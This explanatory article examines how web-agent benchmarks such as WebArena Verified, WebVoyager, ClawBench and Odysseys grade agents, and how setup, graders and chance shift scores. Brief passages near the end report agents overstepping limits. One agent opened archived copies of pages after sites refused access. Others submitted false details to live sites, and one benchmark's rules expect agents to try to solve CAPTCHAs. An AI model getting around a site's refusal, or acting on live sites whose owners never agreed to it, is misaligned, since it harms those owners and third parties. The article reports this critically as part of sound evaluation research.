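Instructions for information tasks now also specify the form of the data. One WebArena task was to give "the full address" of all US international airports within 60 km of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow's *Data Schema Changes*, a guide to the new format, shows the answer from an agent on the leaderboard, a sentence giving the street, town, county, state, postal code and country of Buffalo's airport. It isn't obvious which of these details a correct answer needs. The new instruction specifies the name, state and postal code. The reference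 answer has two entries, one for Buffalo's airport and one for the airport at Niagara Falls, so a program can now easily detect that the agent missed an airport.

The new rules check the status and type of operation that the agent reports, to prevent false positives. Suppose an agent has to open a certain page, reaches it by chance and keeps searching until it runs out of steps. A check of the final address alone would pass this run, but the new rules fail it because the agent never reported success. They also fail an agent that happens to open the right page while looking for a number the task didn't request, because it reports the wrong type of operation.

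These fields can also create new false negatives. If the user asks to see a to-do list and the agent opens it, the agent has done what the user wanted, even if it labels the operation as retrieving data. ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, the introduction to the software, argues that current models seldom have trouble producing valid JSON. This is probably true, but a model can write valid JSON and still choose the wrong label. The stricter format is worth accepting for clear verdicts as long as every agent receives the same instructions, though it means that an agent's scores on the old and new versions aren't directly comparable.

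#### Comparing data by type

The program then converts the data to a standard form before comparing it. In ServiceNow's example, the task is to count each month's successful orders, and the agent writes the months inconsistently, as "Jan", "Feb", "March", "April" and "May". The program changes the months to full lowercase names and the counts to decimal numbers, so 12 becomes 12.0. It does the same to the reference answer, and the run passes because the two lists match.

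Similar rules cover dates, currencies, web addresses and coordinates. They replace the original benchmark's phrase search and model grader. An agent can't pass by adding every number on the page to its answer, because the program compares whole entries. The same answer also gets the same verdict every time, and there is no grading model to pay for.

Such rules work only for the formats they were written to handle. The result file shows the agent's original data next to the converted data so that a tester can see whether the conversion caused a mismatch. Fixed rules also work better for facts than for free text. They can match a month in several spellings, but can't be used to tell whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing.

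#### Checking recorded traffic

ServiceNow checks tasks that change something or lead to a page by using the network traffic between the browser and the site. While the agent works, the testing software saves this traffic in HAR, a standard file format for recording web requests. Each entry includes the address, the method and the site's response code. The method is usually GET for fetching a page and POST for sending a form.

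To check whether an agent published a forum post, the program looks for the POST request that the page sends when a user submits the form, and for the response code 302, which redirects the browser to another page. Unlike the original check, this one doesn't depend on the page's layout or the names of its elements. The same kind of check works for all the sites and can also cover actions that leave no lasting change.

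The main advantage is that testers can regrade a run without the sites, using only the traffic file and the agent's answer. If a reference answer turns out to be wrong, testers can correct it and rescore every saved run of that task. With the original checks of page content, they would have to restore the sites to the state each agent left them in, or run the agents again.

Each result also records the version of the software, a revision number for the task, and two checksums, one for the grading program and one for the tasks. A checksum is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. If two testers report different scores for the same run, they can compare these records to see whether they used the same checks.

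Traffic is still indirect evidence, because it shows what the browser sent and how the site responded, not what the site stored. It normally agrees with the database, but a program that mistakes a response for a sign of success would pass a change that never took place. Checking the stored record would catch this.

#### How much the repairs helped

ServiceNow reports that WebArena Verified reduced false negatives by approximately 11% on the one baseline agent it evaluated, but this could mean either 11% fewer false negatives or a false-negative rate 11 percentage points lower. Gan's group found 12 wrongly rejected runs in GPT 5.5's best setting, or 19% of completed tasks. Cutting the number of false negatives by 11% would correct only one of those runs. Lowering the rate by 11 percentage points would bring it to about 8% and correct seven.

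Either way, the figure comes from one agent, so it doesn't show how much other agents would gain. It also leaves out false positives, which many of the changes were meant to prevent. To measure them, reviewers would have to look at passed runs under the old and new checks, as the experts did for AgentRewardBench.

The audit of the tasks also seems to have missed some problems. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* reviewed 623 single-site tasks from WebArena Verified and rejected 42 (6.7%) as bad or impossible, because the instruction was ambiguous or even a fully capable browser agent couldn't complete the task reliably. That may overstate the number of faulty tasks, because the paper excluded tasks such as drafting a message without sending it, which are clear but leave nothing on the site for an outcome check to find. Reviewers with different standards would probably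 reject a different set.

### Agents that bypass the page

The review of those 623 tasks was part of an experiment with an agent called Baya, which turns the user's request into a Python program and then runs it, rather than clicking through pages like an ordinary web agent. The program uses the sites' programming interfaces, which let software read and change a site's data directly. Where a site has no suitable interface, a prepared function operates a separate browser that the testing software doesn't record.

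Baya can create exactly the forum post a user asked for without sending the form request that the traffic check requires. The check then marks the run as failed. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* therefore didn't use the traffic checks to grade Baya.

This is a milder version of the problem with action matching. The traffic check doesn't require every click to match, since two browser agents that take different routes to the same form will send the same final request. But it relies on the agent using the form, which is unfair only when some agents work outside the recorded browser.

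For Baya, the experimenters went back to the original method of checking the answer or the resulting state of the site. They kept WebArena Verified's clearer instructions and its corrected reference answers, rechecking the answers where necessary. For tasks that only require reaching a page, they opened the page themselves and chose content that appears nowhere else. An agent passed if it reported that content, even if it had never opened the page in a browser.

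On the 581 remaining tasks, Baya completed about 78% on average across three models, while an agent limited to the browser completed about 55%. The scoring is unlikely to explain Baya's lead, because the browser agents could pass either under these rules or through ServiceNow's traffic check, while Baya had only the first option. A tester who relied on traffic checks alone could have ranked the browser agent above Baya.

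For tasks that change a site, checking the stored records is the fairest method when agents work in different ways, because a post or an order is in the database however it got there. WorkArena's results suggest that such checks can also be very accurate. They take more work to write because the writer has to know how each site stores its data, and testers have to save a copy of the relevant records to be able to grade the run again later. When all the agents use a browser, testers can get much of the same information from recorded traffic with less effort.

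## Turning runs into comparable scores

The May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o has at least four scores on WebArena. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists 13.05% with a basic prompt, 19.2% with software that also searches through alternative actions, 23.5% in the BrowserGym framework, and 37.2% in an agent called WebPilot. A difference between two scores therefore reflects a difference between models only if the other conditions match.

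### Conditions that change a score

The way an agent reads and operates a page can matter more than the choice of model. Kim and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna on 789 tasks from WebArena Verified using four web interfaces, each with a limit of 50 turns. The model passed 26.4% of the tasks when it read pages as cleaned text, which often leaves out buttons and input fields. It passed 57.5% and 57.8% with two interfaces that included the accessibility tree, and 67.9% with the team's own interface, which lists each control with its label and context.

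Step budgets are hard to compare because a step has no fixed size. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) describes agent software that lets the model request several actions in one step. *WebArena-Pro* allows every agent 50 browser actions, but the agents still differ in how much text they process and how often they look at the page. OpenAI's Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 tied for the best score, but the Codex run cost $166 and the Claude Code run cost $386.

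When a browser crashes or a site stops responding, as *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* describes, testers can repeat the run, count it as a failure or leave it out. WebTactix, the top agent on Steel.dev's leaderboard, passed 594 tasks and failed 205, and its developers marked 13 "N/A". Its score of 74.3% leaves those 13 out. Counting them as failures would lower the score to 73.2% of all 812 tasks.

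### Surfer 2 and its graders

*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 69.6% on WebArena for an agent that works only from screenshots. OpenAI's o3 divides the task into parts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carries them out, and a smaller model finds where to click. Another copy of o3 checks each proposed answer and sends the agent back to work if something is missing. The planning model can take 20 steps, and the acting model can take 50 on each part it receives, so a run can contain hundreds of actions, compared with a limit of 30 for the original WebArena agents.

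The team also added short prompts for different task categories, an idea loosely based on OpenAI's use of a separate prompt for each site. The results don't isolate the effect of these prompts, but Andreux and colleagues mention that minor wording changes moved accuracy by 5–10% in their experiments, which is enough to change the order of most leaderboards.

Surfer 2's developers also changed the grading. WebArena checks 176 tasks by looking for required phrases and 45 by exact comparison. For these tasks, the developers used the majority verdict of five GPT-4.1 judges instead. They also corrected 71 tasks, for example by changing a reference answer from 24 orders to 21. The agent scored 67.4% without the corrections, so they added about 18 tasks to its total. There is no similar figure for the judges, which could raise or lower the score because they accept correct answers in unexpected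 wording but reject padded ones that a phrase search would pass.

Voting removes only some of the judges' errors, because the five judges are five calls to one model. An error in the model's reading of a task may well recur in all five calls, in which case voting can't correct it. If the errors were independent, five judges that were each wrong 10% of the time would produce a wrong majority less than 1% of the time. The new grading may still be more accurate than the old, but comparing Surfer 2 with an agent graded by the original checks mixes the quality of the agent with the choice of grader.

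Surfer 2's success rate rises to 84.9% if a task counts as passed when any of ten attempts succeeds. Researchers call this measure pass@10, and the ordinary rate pass@1. Developers can use pass@10 to see which tasks the agent can do at least sometimes. It is a much weaker guide to what a user would get, since someone who wants one order placed can't make ten attempts and keep the best. Repeated attempts also give a faulty check more chances to pass a failed attempt. If a check wrongly passes 4% of failed attempts, independently each time, a task the agent can never do will pass at least once in ten attempts about a third of the time.

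### One interface for all agents

BrowserGym reduces these differences by connecting agents and benchmarks through one interface. At each step, it gives the agent the page's address, the accessibility tree with a number for each element, a screenshot, the goal and the previous action. The agent then chooses from a defined set of actions. Miyai and colleagues used 15 of them. A companion package, AgentLab, runs the experiments and keeps records for reproducing and studying them. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* compares models on six benchmarks using both packages.

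Differences between models are easier to interpret when the setup is roughly constant. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, collects WebArena scores from BrowserGym that range from 13.6% for GPT-4o-mini, an old, small OpenAI model, to 51.2% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

However, Gemini 3 Pro can score higher than 51.2%. It reached 71.6% in OpAgent, which adds separate planning and checking roles and a second model trained to locate page elements. A shared setup can also suit some models better than others. On *WebArena-Pro*, Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 30.3% of tasks with an agent built on BrowserGym and 48.0% with OpenCode, a general programming agent, though the two agents also had different tools for audio and video.

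Two runs that both use BrowserGym may not be comparable, because it supports more than one kind of agent. Miyai and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 102 tasks, and it passed 50.0% with the standard BrowserGym agent and 19.6% with a variant that writes its actions as code. A researcher comparing models should use the same setup for each one, while a company choosing a product should test the complete agent it would use.

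### How much of a difference is chance

Even under identical conditions, a score depends on which tasks the authors happened to write. Statisticians treat the tasks as a random sample from a larger pool of similar ones. If an agent passes a share p of n independent tasks, the 95% margin of error is

±1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

At a success rate of 60%, this gives a margin of ±3.4 percentage points for WebArena's 812 tasks, ±6.0 for 258 tasks, and ±7.5 for 165.

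Steel.dev lists two scores whose difference is probably due to chance. In October 2026, NVIDIA published WebArena scores for two versions of its model Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, both with a limit of 100 steps. The full-precision version passed 50.25% of the tasks. A version compressed to about 24 GB passed 50.86%, or five more tasks. Compression normally makes a model less accurate, so it is unlikely to have improved this one.

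#### Tasks from one template

WebArena's tasks aren't independent, because its authors made them from templates, with an average of 3.4 tasks each. An agent that can't find the store's sales reports will probably fail every task that asks for one. The correlation ρ measures how strongly results within a template go together. It is 0 if passing one version says nothing about the others, and 1 if the agent always passes either all versions or none. With m tasks per template, the margin grows by a factor of

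√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For m = 3.4 and an assumed ρ of 0.5, the factor is √2.2, or about 1.48, which widens the margin from ±3.4 to about ±5.0. The 812 tasks then give as much information as 369 independent ones. The true correlation will vary from agent to agent. *WebArena-Pro* has a separate template for each of its 300 tasks, and its margin at the same success rate is ±5.5, so it is almost as precise with far fewer runs.

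ServiceNow proposes reporting an average by template along with a 95% confidence interval. To calculate the average, a tester finds the success rate within each template and then averages those rates. Suppose an agent passes all nine versions of one task and fails the only version of another. Its ordinary success rate is 90%, but its average by template is 50%. The average by template weights every kind of request equally, which seems fairer when the number of versions depends only on how the authors happened to fill in the blanks. This prevents a few large templates from dominating the score, though it doesn't make the score more precise.

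#### Repeated runs

Language models can behave differently on each attempt, so an agent's score can change from run to run. For example, an agent that always passes half of the 812 tasks, never passes 30%, and passes each of the remaining 20% half the time would average 60%. On the same tasks, a single run would normally score within about 1.5 points of that average, and the mean of five runs would normally be within 0.7 points.

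Five runs are therefore a good way to find out whether a new prompt helps on these tasks, but they add little information about how the agent would do on other tasks of the same kind. For independent tasks, the margin on that broader estimate shrinks only from ±3.4 to ±3.1, because the tester has repeated old tasks instead of adding new ones.

When two agents attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task is more precise than comparing their overall pass rates. Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, ran several models on all 812 tasks of WebArena Verified. GPT-5.2 passed 60.1% at $0.335 per task, and GPT-5 mini passed 55.0% at $0.053, a difference of 5.1 points. If the two had attempted separate sets of independent tasks, the margin of error on that difference would be ±4.8 points, or about ±7 with the template correlation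 assumed above.

But most tasks are easy enough for both agents or too hard for both, and only the rest affect the difference in scores. If one agent passed 60 tasks that the other failed, and failed 40 that the other passed, the difference would be 2.5 points with a margin of ±2.4 (again ignoring templates). Readers can do this calculation only if the developers publish results for each task, which takes them almost no effort.

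### Smaller sets of tasks

A full run takes time and money, so many teams use a subset. The table applies GPT-5.2's average cost from Wei and colleagues to four task sets. The margins of error assume independent tasks and a success rate of 60%.

| Set | Tasks | Approximate cost of one run | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena or WebArena Verified | 812 | $272 | ±3.4 |
| WebArena Verified Hard, software release | 258 | $86 | ±6.0 |
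| WebArena-Lite | 165 | $55 | ±7.5 |
| WebArena Verified Hard, paper | 137 | $46 | ±8.2 |

WebArena Verified Hard is the name of two different sets of tasks. ServiceNow's paper describes a set of 137 difficult tasks that reduces the cost of evaluation by 83%, which matches the reduction in the number of tasks. The set in ServiceNow's software release has 258 tasks, 68% fewer than the full benchmark. A score on "Hard" therefore means little without the number of tasks or the software version. The savings may be smaller than these percentages suggest, because hard tasks usually take more steps.

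A score on a set of hard tasks also can't substitute for a score on the full benchmark, because it will normally be lower by an amount that depends on the agent. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of the full score. Kim and colleagues used 100 randomly chosen tasks for their first experiments, which leaves a margin of error of almost ten points. That is precise enough to rule out a bad design, but not to rank two good ones.

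Results for parts of a subset are even less reliable. *WebATLAS* gives two sets of figures for the same baseline agent on WebArena-Lite, probably from separate runs. The agent passed 54.3% of the store administration tasks in one and 42.9% in the other. The percentages imply 35 such tasks, so the gap of more than 11 points is a difference of four tasks.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

The table lists some of the main results, each with its setup and checks. Some rows come from the leaderboard, and the rest come from research papers and developers' own reports.

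| Date | Model and setup | Score | Tasks and checks | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4, basic agent, 30 actions | 14.4% | WebArena, original checks | Zhou and colleagues |
| January 2025 | OpenAI's Operator, a prompt for each site | 58.1% | WebArena | Steel.dev |
| October 2025 | Surfer 2, with o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.6% | WebArena, 71 tasks corrected, five model judges | Andreux and colleagues |
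| January 2026 | OpAgent, with Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | WebArena | *From Question Answering to Task Completion* |
| February 2026 | WebTactix, with DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.3% | WebArena, 13 tasks left out | Steel.dev |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 60.1% | WebArena Verified | Wei and colleagues |
| October 2026 | GPT-5.6 Luna, WEB$HELL interface, 50 turns | 67.9% | WebArena Verified, 789 tasks | Kim and colleagues |
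| November 2026 | NorthCUA-Pro | 73.9% | WebArena Verified | *NorthCUA Technical Report* |

The fall from 74.3% to 60.1% in early 2026 does not mean agents got worse, because WebTactix is a complex agent tested on the original benchmark, while GPT-5.2 worked alone on the audited version. Scores on WebArena-Lite, either Hard subset, and WebArena-Pro belong in separate tables, as do pass@10 scores.

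The rise in scores since 2023, from 14% to more than 70%, is real, because it is too large to be explained by any change of grader or prompt described here. The BrowserGym scores show that better models account for much of the rise, and GPT-4o's four scores show that better setups account for much of the rest. The best score on the original benchmark has risen by less than five points since October 2025, possibly because of the errors that remain in its checks or because developers have moved to newer versions of it.

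The *NorthCUA Technical Report* gives WebArena Verified scores for the newest models: 71.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 71.3% for Claude Fable 5, 70.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 65.8% for Gemini 4 Argon. With the template correlation assumed earlier, the margin of error on each score is four to five points, so NorthCUA-Pro's lead over GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models is too small to rank them. Its 8.1-point lead over Gemini 4 Argon is harder to explain by chance, but could still come partly from the setup, because NorthCUA-Pro learned to work in agent software its developers built for it.

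Public leaderboards are useful for finding results, but their figures should be checked against other sources. Steel.dev lists 14.9% for the 2023 GPT-4 agent, whose own paper reports 14.41%. It also attributes BrowserGym's score of 23.5% to GPT-4o, while *From Question Answering to Task Completion* attributes the same score to GPT-4. The leaderboard's notes are often more informative than its ranking, as with the one on WebTactix's 13 missing tasks. According to the notes, several high-scoring commercial agents use undisclosed models.

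### Skill or familiarity

Anyone can download WebArena's tasks, reference answers and sites. This made the audits of its checks possible, but it also means a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the test.

A model can become familiar with a benchmark through training. It may have read the tasks on the web, which outsiders can't easily rule out. Some developers also train on the sites deliberately, and Steel.dev lists small models with versions made specifically for WebArena. Such a model may learn where to find sales reports in Magento, which is useful to a shop that runs Magento but won't help much with other software.

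Generated training tasks make the boundary less clear. NorthCUA's developers make new tasks from an existing task and its check by extracting a part, changing a condition or joining it to another task. If the original came from a test set, the new task could resemble it as closely as two WebArena tasks from one template resemble each other. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes dividing the data by source, which should keep variants of one original from appearing in both the training and test data. Other developers who generate tasks this way need a similar rule, and should state whether any benchmark was among their sources.

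An agent can also learn about the sites without training. Before its evaluation, the agent in *WebATLAS* explores them and writes notes on where each action leads and which date formats a form accepts. To avoid leaking information from the test, it receives no reward for completing tasks during this phase. On WebArena-Lite, adding summarized notes to the baseline agent raised its score from 47.9% to 57.4%, a gain of about 16 tasks. The full system, which also has a planner and simulates actions, reached 63.0%. Unprocessed notes lowered the baseline score to 44.8%, so access to the sites was not enough by itself.

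Letting an agent explore the sites before the test is reasonable, since a company deploying an agent on its own software would presumably do the same. But the resulting score isn't comparable with that of an agent seeing the sites for the first time. The same applies to prompts written for particular sites and to agents that carry memories from one test task to the next. Agent Workflow Memory, a system from 2024, saves procedures from runs it classifies as successful and uses them in later tasks. On a benchmark with several tasks per template, this makes the later ones easier, so the score may depend on the order of the tasks.

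The most serious problem arises when the agent can reach the answers during a run. An agent that can search the open web might find a published copy of the reference answers, even without looking for it. Kim and colleagues therefore excluded pages with reference answers from search results and blocked direct access to them. NorthCUA's developers keep the values that a check uses out of the material the acting agent receives. When tasks need only the self-hosted sites, testers can block all other addresses and review the network logs for attempts to reach them.

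Private tasks would protect against most of this, but outsiders couldn't check the reference answers for errors, and WebArena's history suggests that some would be wrong. A reasonable compromise is to publish most tasks and keep a smaller private set from different templates. If the two sets are equally difficult, a large gap between an agent's scores on them would be a warning sign.

New benchmarks offer some evidence that current agents have general skill. The best general programming agents passed most of the tasks in *WebArena-Pro*. Few of its applications have a counterpart in WebArena, so the agents could hardly have passed by remembering the older benchmark. These results don't show how many of the 70-odd points on WebArena come from familiarity, because the two benchmarks' tasks differ in difficulty as well as novelty.

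Self-hosted sites allow a cleaner test for memorization that needs no new tasks. A tester could change the data, for instance by moving the customer's last shampoo order to another date, and update the reference answer to match. An agent that reads the order history would do as well as before, while one that had memorized the published answer would give the old date.

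## Testing on live websites

On a live website, testers can't change the date of a customer's order to find out whether an agent has memorized an answer. They also can't reset the site after a run or look in its database. Many researchers accept these limits because people will use agents on live websites.

### The case for live testing

WebArena has only one shop and one forum. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that self-hosted benchmarks can include only a few websites because modern sites are so hard to copy in full. They add that the same request can be much harder on one site than on another because of differences in design. Their live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 websites.

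Live sites also have current designs. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) lists features that copies often lack, such as elaborate date pickers, sliders for choosing a range, pop-up banners and pages that keep loading as the user scrolls. Some sites draw part of the page as a picture, so an agent that reads the page's code may not find the buttons in that part.

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) argues for testing on live sites because a useful agent has to cope with their ads, pop-ups and constant updates. Some requests, such as finding today's price for a flight, also need information that a copy can't have.

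### Grading without the database

WebVoyager, which became the most widely used live benchmark, has 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, Booking, GitHub and Google Flights. GPT-4 Turbo wrote most of the tasks from examples, some adapted from Mind2Web, and people checked the results. Annotators could give a complete and fairly stable reference answer for only 22.3% of the tasks. The others were open-ended, had too many right answers to list, or depended on information that changes.

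People therefore graded the runs by checking every screenshot and action to decide whether the agent had completed the task. Because the screenshots are saved, graders can check an answer that was true only on the day of the run. If an agent reports a fare of $240, a grader can find that fare in the screenshot even after the airline has changed it. The agent that He and colleagues built on GPT-4V completed 59.1% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps.

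*AssistantBench* (2024) avoids changing answers altogether. Each of its 214 tasks has an answer that should stay the same, and a program scores how well the words of the agent's answer match those of the reference. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of the agent's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that the agent gave):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

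If the reference has four words, and the agent's six-word answer includes three of them, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and F1 is 0.6. Scoring against a fixed reference takes little computation, but it doesn't work for questions about current prices or tasks that end in an action. Answers meant to be stable can also go out of date, and Dong and colleagues found five broken tasks in this benchmark.

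#### Model judges for live tests

Human review is slow, so He and colleagues also tried GPT-4V as a judge. Its verdicts matched human verdicts on 85.3% of runs when it received the task, the agent's answer and all the screenshots from the run. Xue and colleagues applied WebVoyager's method to other agents and found less agreement, 73.9% on average with GPT-4o as the judge and 78.7% with OpenAI's o4-mini. The judge often accepted answers that the agents had made up, and long runs produced more screenshots than it could handle well.

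Xue and colleagues therefore built WebJudge, which ignores the agent's final answer and works in three steps:

1. A model lists the task's main requirements, such as a restaurant's location and minimum rating.
2. It describes each screenshot, rates its relevance from 1 to 5, and keeps the most relevant ones.
3. It decides whether the agent succeeded, using the task, the requirements, the chosen screenshots and the list of actions.

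WebJudge with o4-mini agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, averaged over six agents. For OpenAI's Operator, people counted 184 successes in 300 runs and WebJudge counted 175. Their verdicts differed on 49 runs, so WebJudge must have passed 20 runs that people failed and failed 29 that people passed.

Such errors don't always cancel so well. WebJudge's success rate for Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 was 9 points below the rate from human evaluation, which increased Operator's lead over Claude from 5 points to 11.

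Human evaluators found that Operator completed 61.3% of the tasks, Claude Computer Use 3.7 completed 56.3%, and the other four agents completed between 28.0% and 30.7%. Browser Use, one of those four, had a published score of 89% on WebVoyager. Its scores differ partly because WebVoyager's tasks are easier. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that runs one Google search, opens a result and looks for the answer. It completed 51 of 100 sampled tasks from WebVoyager but 22 of 100 from Online-Mind2Web.

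#### Longer tasks

In *Odysseys*, Jang, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 200 much longer tasks, most of which involve several websites. They collected browsing histories from 248 people and had GPT-5.4 combine related activities into 90 tasks. They wrote another 30 themselves, and GPT-5.4 generated the remaining 80 from examples. In one task, the agent has to find ten knee surgeons in New York, enter their details in a spreadsheet and leave each surgeon's profile page open in a tab.

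Each task comes with a list of about six requirements. A model judge checks them one at a time against the screenshots and actions, and the run succeeds only if it meets them all. On 120 runs that people had labeled, this method gave the right verdict 92.6% of the time, compared with 75.2% for the older Online-Mind2Web judge. The Online-Mind2Web judge missed about 30% of the successful runs, while the new method missed 3%. All 120 runs came from Claude Opus 4.6, so the method may be less accurate for other models.

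Opus 4.6 also had the best score, 44.5%, but it completed only 11.0% of the 109 hardest tasks. Each task could run for up to 100 steps, which took about 30 minutes and cost about $2.50.

### Stopping before the order goes through

Agents in Odysseys mostly search and compare, and don't have to complete purchases or submit forms. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the actions that other live benchmarks avoid. Its 153 tasks on 144 live websites include buying products, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

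To prepare a task, a person completes it in a browser that records everything. The person then specifies the address, method and required fields of the request that would place the order or send the application. When an agent later attempts the task on the real website, software monitors its browser's traffic. If the browser sends a matching request, the software saves the contents and blocks the request before it reaches the site.

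A matching request doesn't prove that the agent finished the task. On a cosmetics shop's site, the checkout page sent a matching request with an empty street address, city and phone number while the agent was still filling in the form. Zhang and colleagues therefore use Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge to compare the agent's record and any blocked request with the human example.

Sonnet 4.6 was again the best of eight models, passing 33.3% of the tasks. Qwen 3.5 passed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%. On 68 of the 153 tasks, all eight models failed. In seven of 26 sampled failures by Sonnet 4.6, the agent had stopped just before the final click.

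These results depend more on the judge than on the blocking software. Across all the models, about 215 of the 1,224 runs passed, but the software blocked a final request in only 111. In at least 104 of the passes, the judge had no blocked request to examine. The grading rules allow this. For example, an agent can pass if it does everything correctly until the site asks for a phone number or rejects the fake credit card provided for the test.

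Zhang and colleagues report that the judge agreed with human reviewers on 93.5% of the runs by Sonnet 4.6 and 85.0% of those by GPT-5.4. For Sonnet 4.6, the judge passed 51 runs and the reviewers passed 53, with 47 in common. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13. Their verdicts differed on 23 runs, which is the sum of 10 and 13, so they had no passes in common. A judge that failed every GPT-5.4 run would have agreed with the reviewers more often, 91.5% of the time. The judge's total for GPT-5.4 is still roughly right, but its verdicts don't show which tasks the model completed.

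#### Harm to third parties

A faulty agent on a live site can waste a company's time or take an appointment that someone else needs, whereas on a copied shop it harms nobody. In 153 human runs, the ClawBench software blocked every final request it should have and let all ordinary page loads through. Zhang and colleagues also inspected 464 other requests containing words such as "submit" or "payment" and found none that committed the user to anything. They left out tasks that involve several irreversible steps because the software is designed to block only one.

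Agents still create accounts, fill shopping carts and begin checkouts on live sites whose owners didn't agree to take part. In one run, an agent completed a car insurance form for a fictional driver from Toronto, using a New York postal code. The site then displayed quotes, so it may have received at least some of the false details.

CAPTCHAs raise a related problem, because a site that shows one is trying to keep programs out. Zhang and colleagues say that their materials are not for bypassing such protections, but under their grading rules an agent should try to solve a CAPTCHA and fails the task if it can't. He and colleagues instead told their agent to respect the sites' rules and look for the information elsewhere. Even an agent that isn't expected to solve CAPTCHAs may get around a site's refusal. When sites denied access in Odysseys, Opus 4.6 sometimes opened old copies of their pages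 in an internet archive.

### Operator's two scores

OpenAI reported that Operator completed 87% of WebVoyager's tasks. Akkil and colleagues tested Operator on their revised version of the benchmark, and it completed 68.6%. They had first audited all 643 original tasks, with two people reviewing each one, and compared how different developers ran the test.

The audit found 11 kinds of problem. Five concern the tasks:

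- **The website.** Most tasks start on a particular site but don't require the agent to stay there. An agent that can't find a recipe on Allrecipes may get one through a search engine instead.
- **The wording.** One task is to "book" a hotel in Paris, although its authors only wanted the agent to find one.
- **Fixed dates.** More than 75 tasks contain dates that have since passed or soon would. Developers moved them forward in different ways, which changes how far an agent has to click through a calendar.
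- **The time of day.** The answer to a request for locksmiths that are "open now" depends on when and where the test runs.
- **Easy questions.** About 15% of the tasks hardly need a web agent. A language model probably knows the world record for the men's 100 meters already.

The other six concern how developers ran and graded the test: where the agent was located, how they handled CAPTCHAs and outages, how they graded the results, what counted as success, whether they changed the task list, and whether they reported only a success rate. The table shows how much the procedures differed.

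| Agent | Tasks | Grading | Location | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-E | 643 | one person per task | India | 73.2% |
| Runner H | not stated | model judge, five screenshots | United States | 67% |
| Browser Use | 588 | model judge, then people rechecked failures | not stated | 89% |
| Skyvern 2.0 | 635 | model judge | not stated | 85.8% |
| Project Mariner | some removed | three people per task | not stated | 83.5% |
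| Operator | some removed | not stated | not stated | 87% |

Some of these choices clearly raise scores. Browser Use's developers removed 55 tasks as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues consider many of them merely difficult. If those 55 counted as failures, the score would fall from 89% to about 81%. The developers also had people recheck only the runs that the model judge hadn't passed, so corrections could raise the score but not lower it. Skyvern's developers made some tasks easier, for instance by asking for a cookie recipe with at least 4.5 stars instead of five.

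#### The revised benchmark

Emergence WebVoyager has 535 tasks. Each names the website to use, and an agent that finds the answer elsewhere fails. A script fills in the dates just before the test. For example, a hotel stay in Bali always begins 20 days after the test. If an essential site shows a CAPTCHA, a person may step in. Testers may also repeat a run after an outage or a block, but not after a mistake by the agent or a bug in its software.

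Every task has written criteria for success, and two researchers review each one independently. They agreed 95.9% of the time. Two graders who each passed 68.6% of the runs at random would have agreed on only about 57%. The criteria therefore seem clear, although two people can also apply the same mistaken criterion in the same way.

Operator completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking. Its runs took between 29 seconds and almost 23 minutes.

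#### What could explain the gap

With 535 tasks, the margin of error is about four points, so chance can't account for a difference of 18. Harder tasks explain some of it. Akkil and colleagues removed the easy questions, and about 10% of the new benchmark needs deeper reasoning, more steps or changing information. If Operator passed all the easy questions in OpenAI's test, it passed about 85% of the rest. If it failed every task in that harder 10% of the new benchmark and still passed 85% of the others, it would have scored about 76%. Even these extreme assumptions leave almost eight points unexplained.

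OpenAI removed some tasks, which could account for much of the remainder. If it removed 55, as Browser Use's developers did, and Operator would have failed them all, the original score on the full set would have been about 80% instead of 87%. The rule about staying on the named site probably also lowered the new score. The grading may have differed, and a model judge that relies on the agent's final answer passes too many runs. Operator and the websites may also have changed between the two tests. Human help with CAPTCHAs, however, should have raised the new score of 68.6%.

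Without OpenAI's task list and grading method, nobody can say how much each difference contributed to the gap between the two scores, so the 68.6% is not a correction of the 87%. The 68.6% is more useful for comparisons because other developers can follow the same procedure.

### Sites that change and sites that refuse

Site drift is any change in a live website that alters or breaks an existing task. In 2025, Xue and colleagues randomly sampled 650 tasks from Mind2Web, which was then two years old, and found that 47% were invalid or had an outdated record of the correct steps. Some of the tasks with outdated records may still be possible using different steps, so the share that can no longer be completed is probably lower.

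Drift can also break a task's success check when the task can still be done. OSWorld, the desktop benchmark, runs on virtual machines that testers can reset, but some of its tasks in the Chrome browser use live websites. The checks for these tasks look for particular elements in a page's code, such as a class name. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to the websites' layout, addresses and functions had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. They report that this understated the success rate of UI-TARS, an open agent model, by 28 percentage points on these tasks.

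The 13 broken tasks were 28% of the 46, so the score could have been 28 points too low only if UI-TARS would have completed all of them. If it would have completed half, the score would have been about 14 points too low. Either way, a developer who saw only the score would have blamed the agent.

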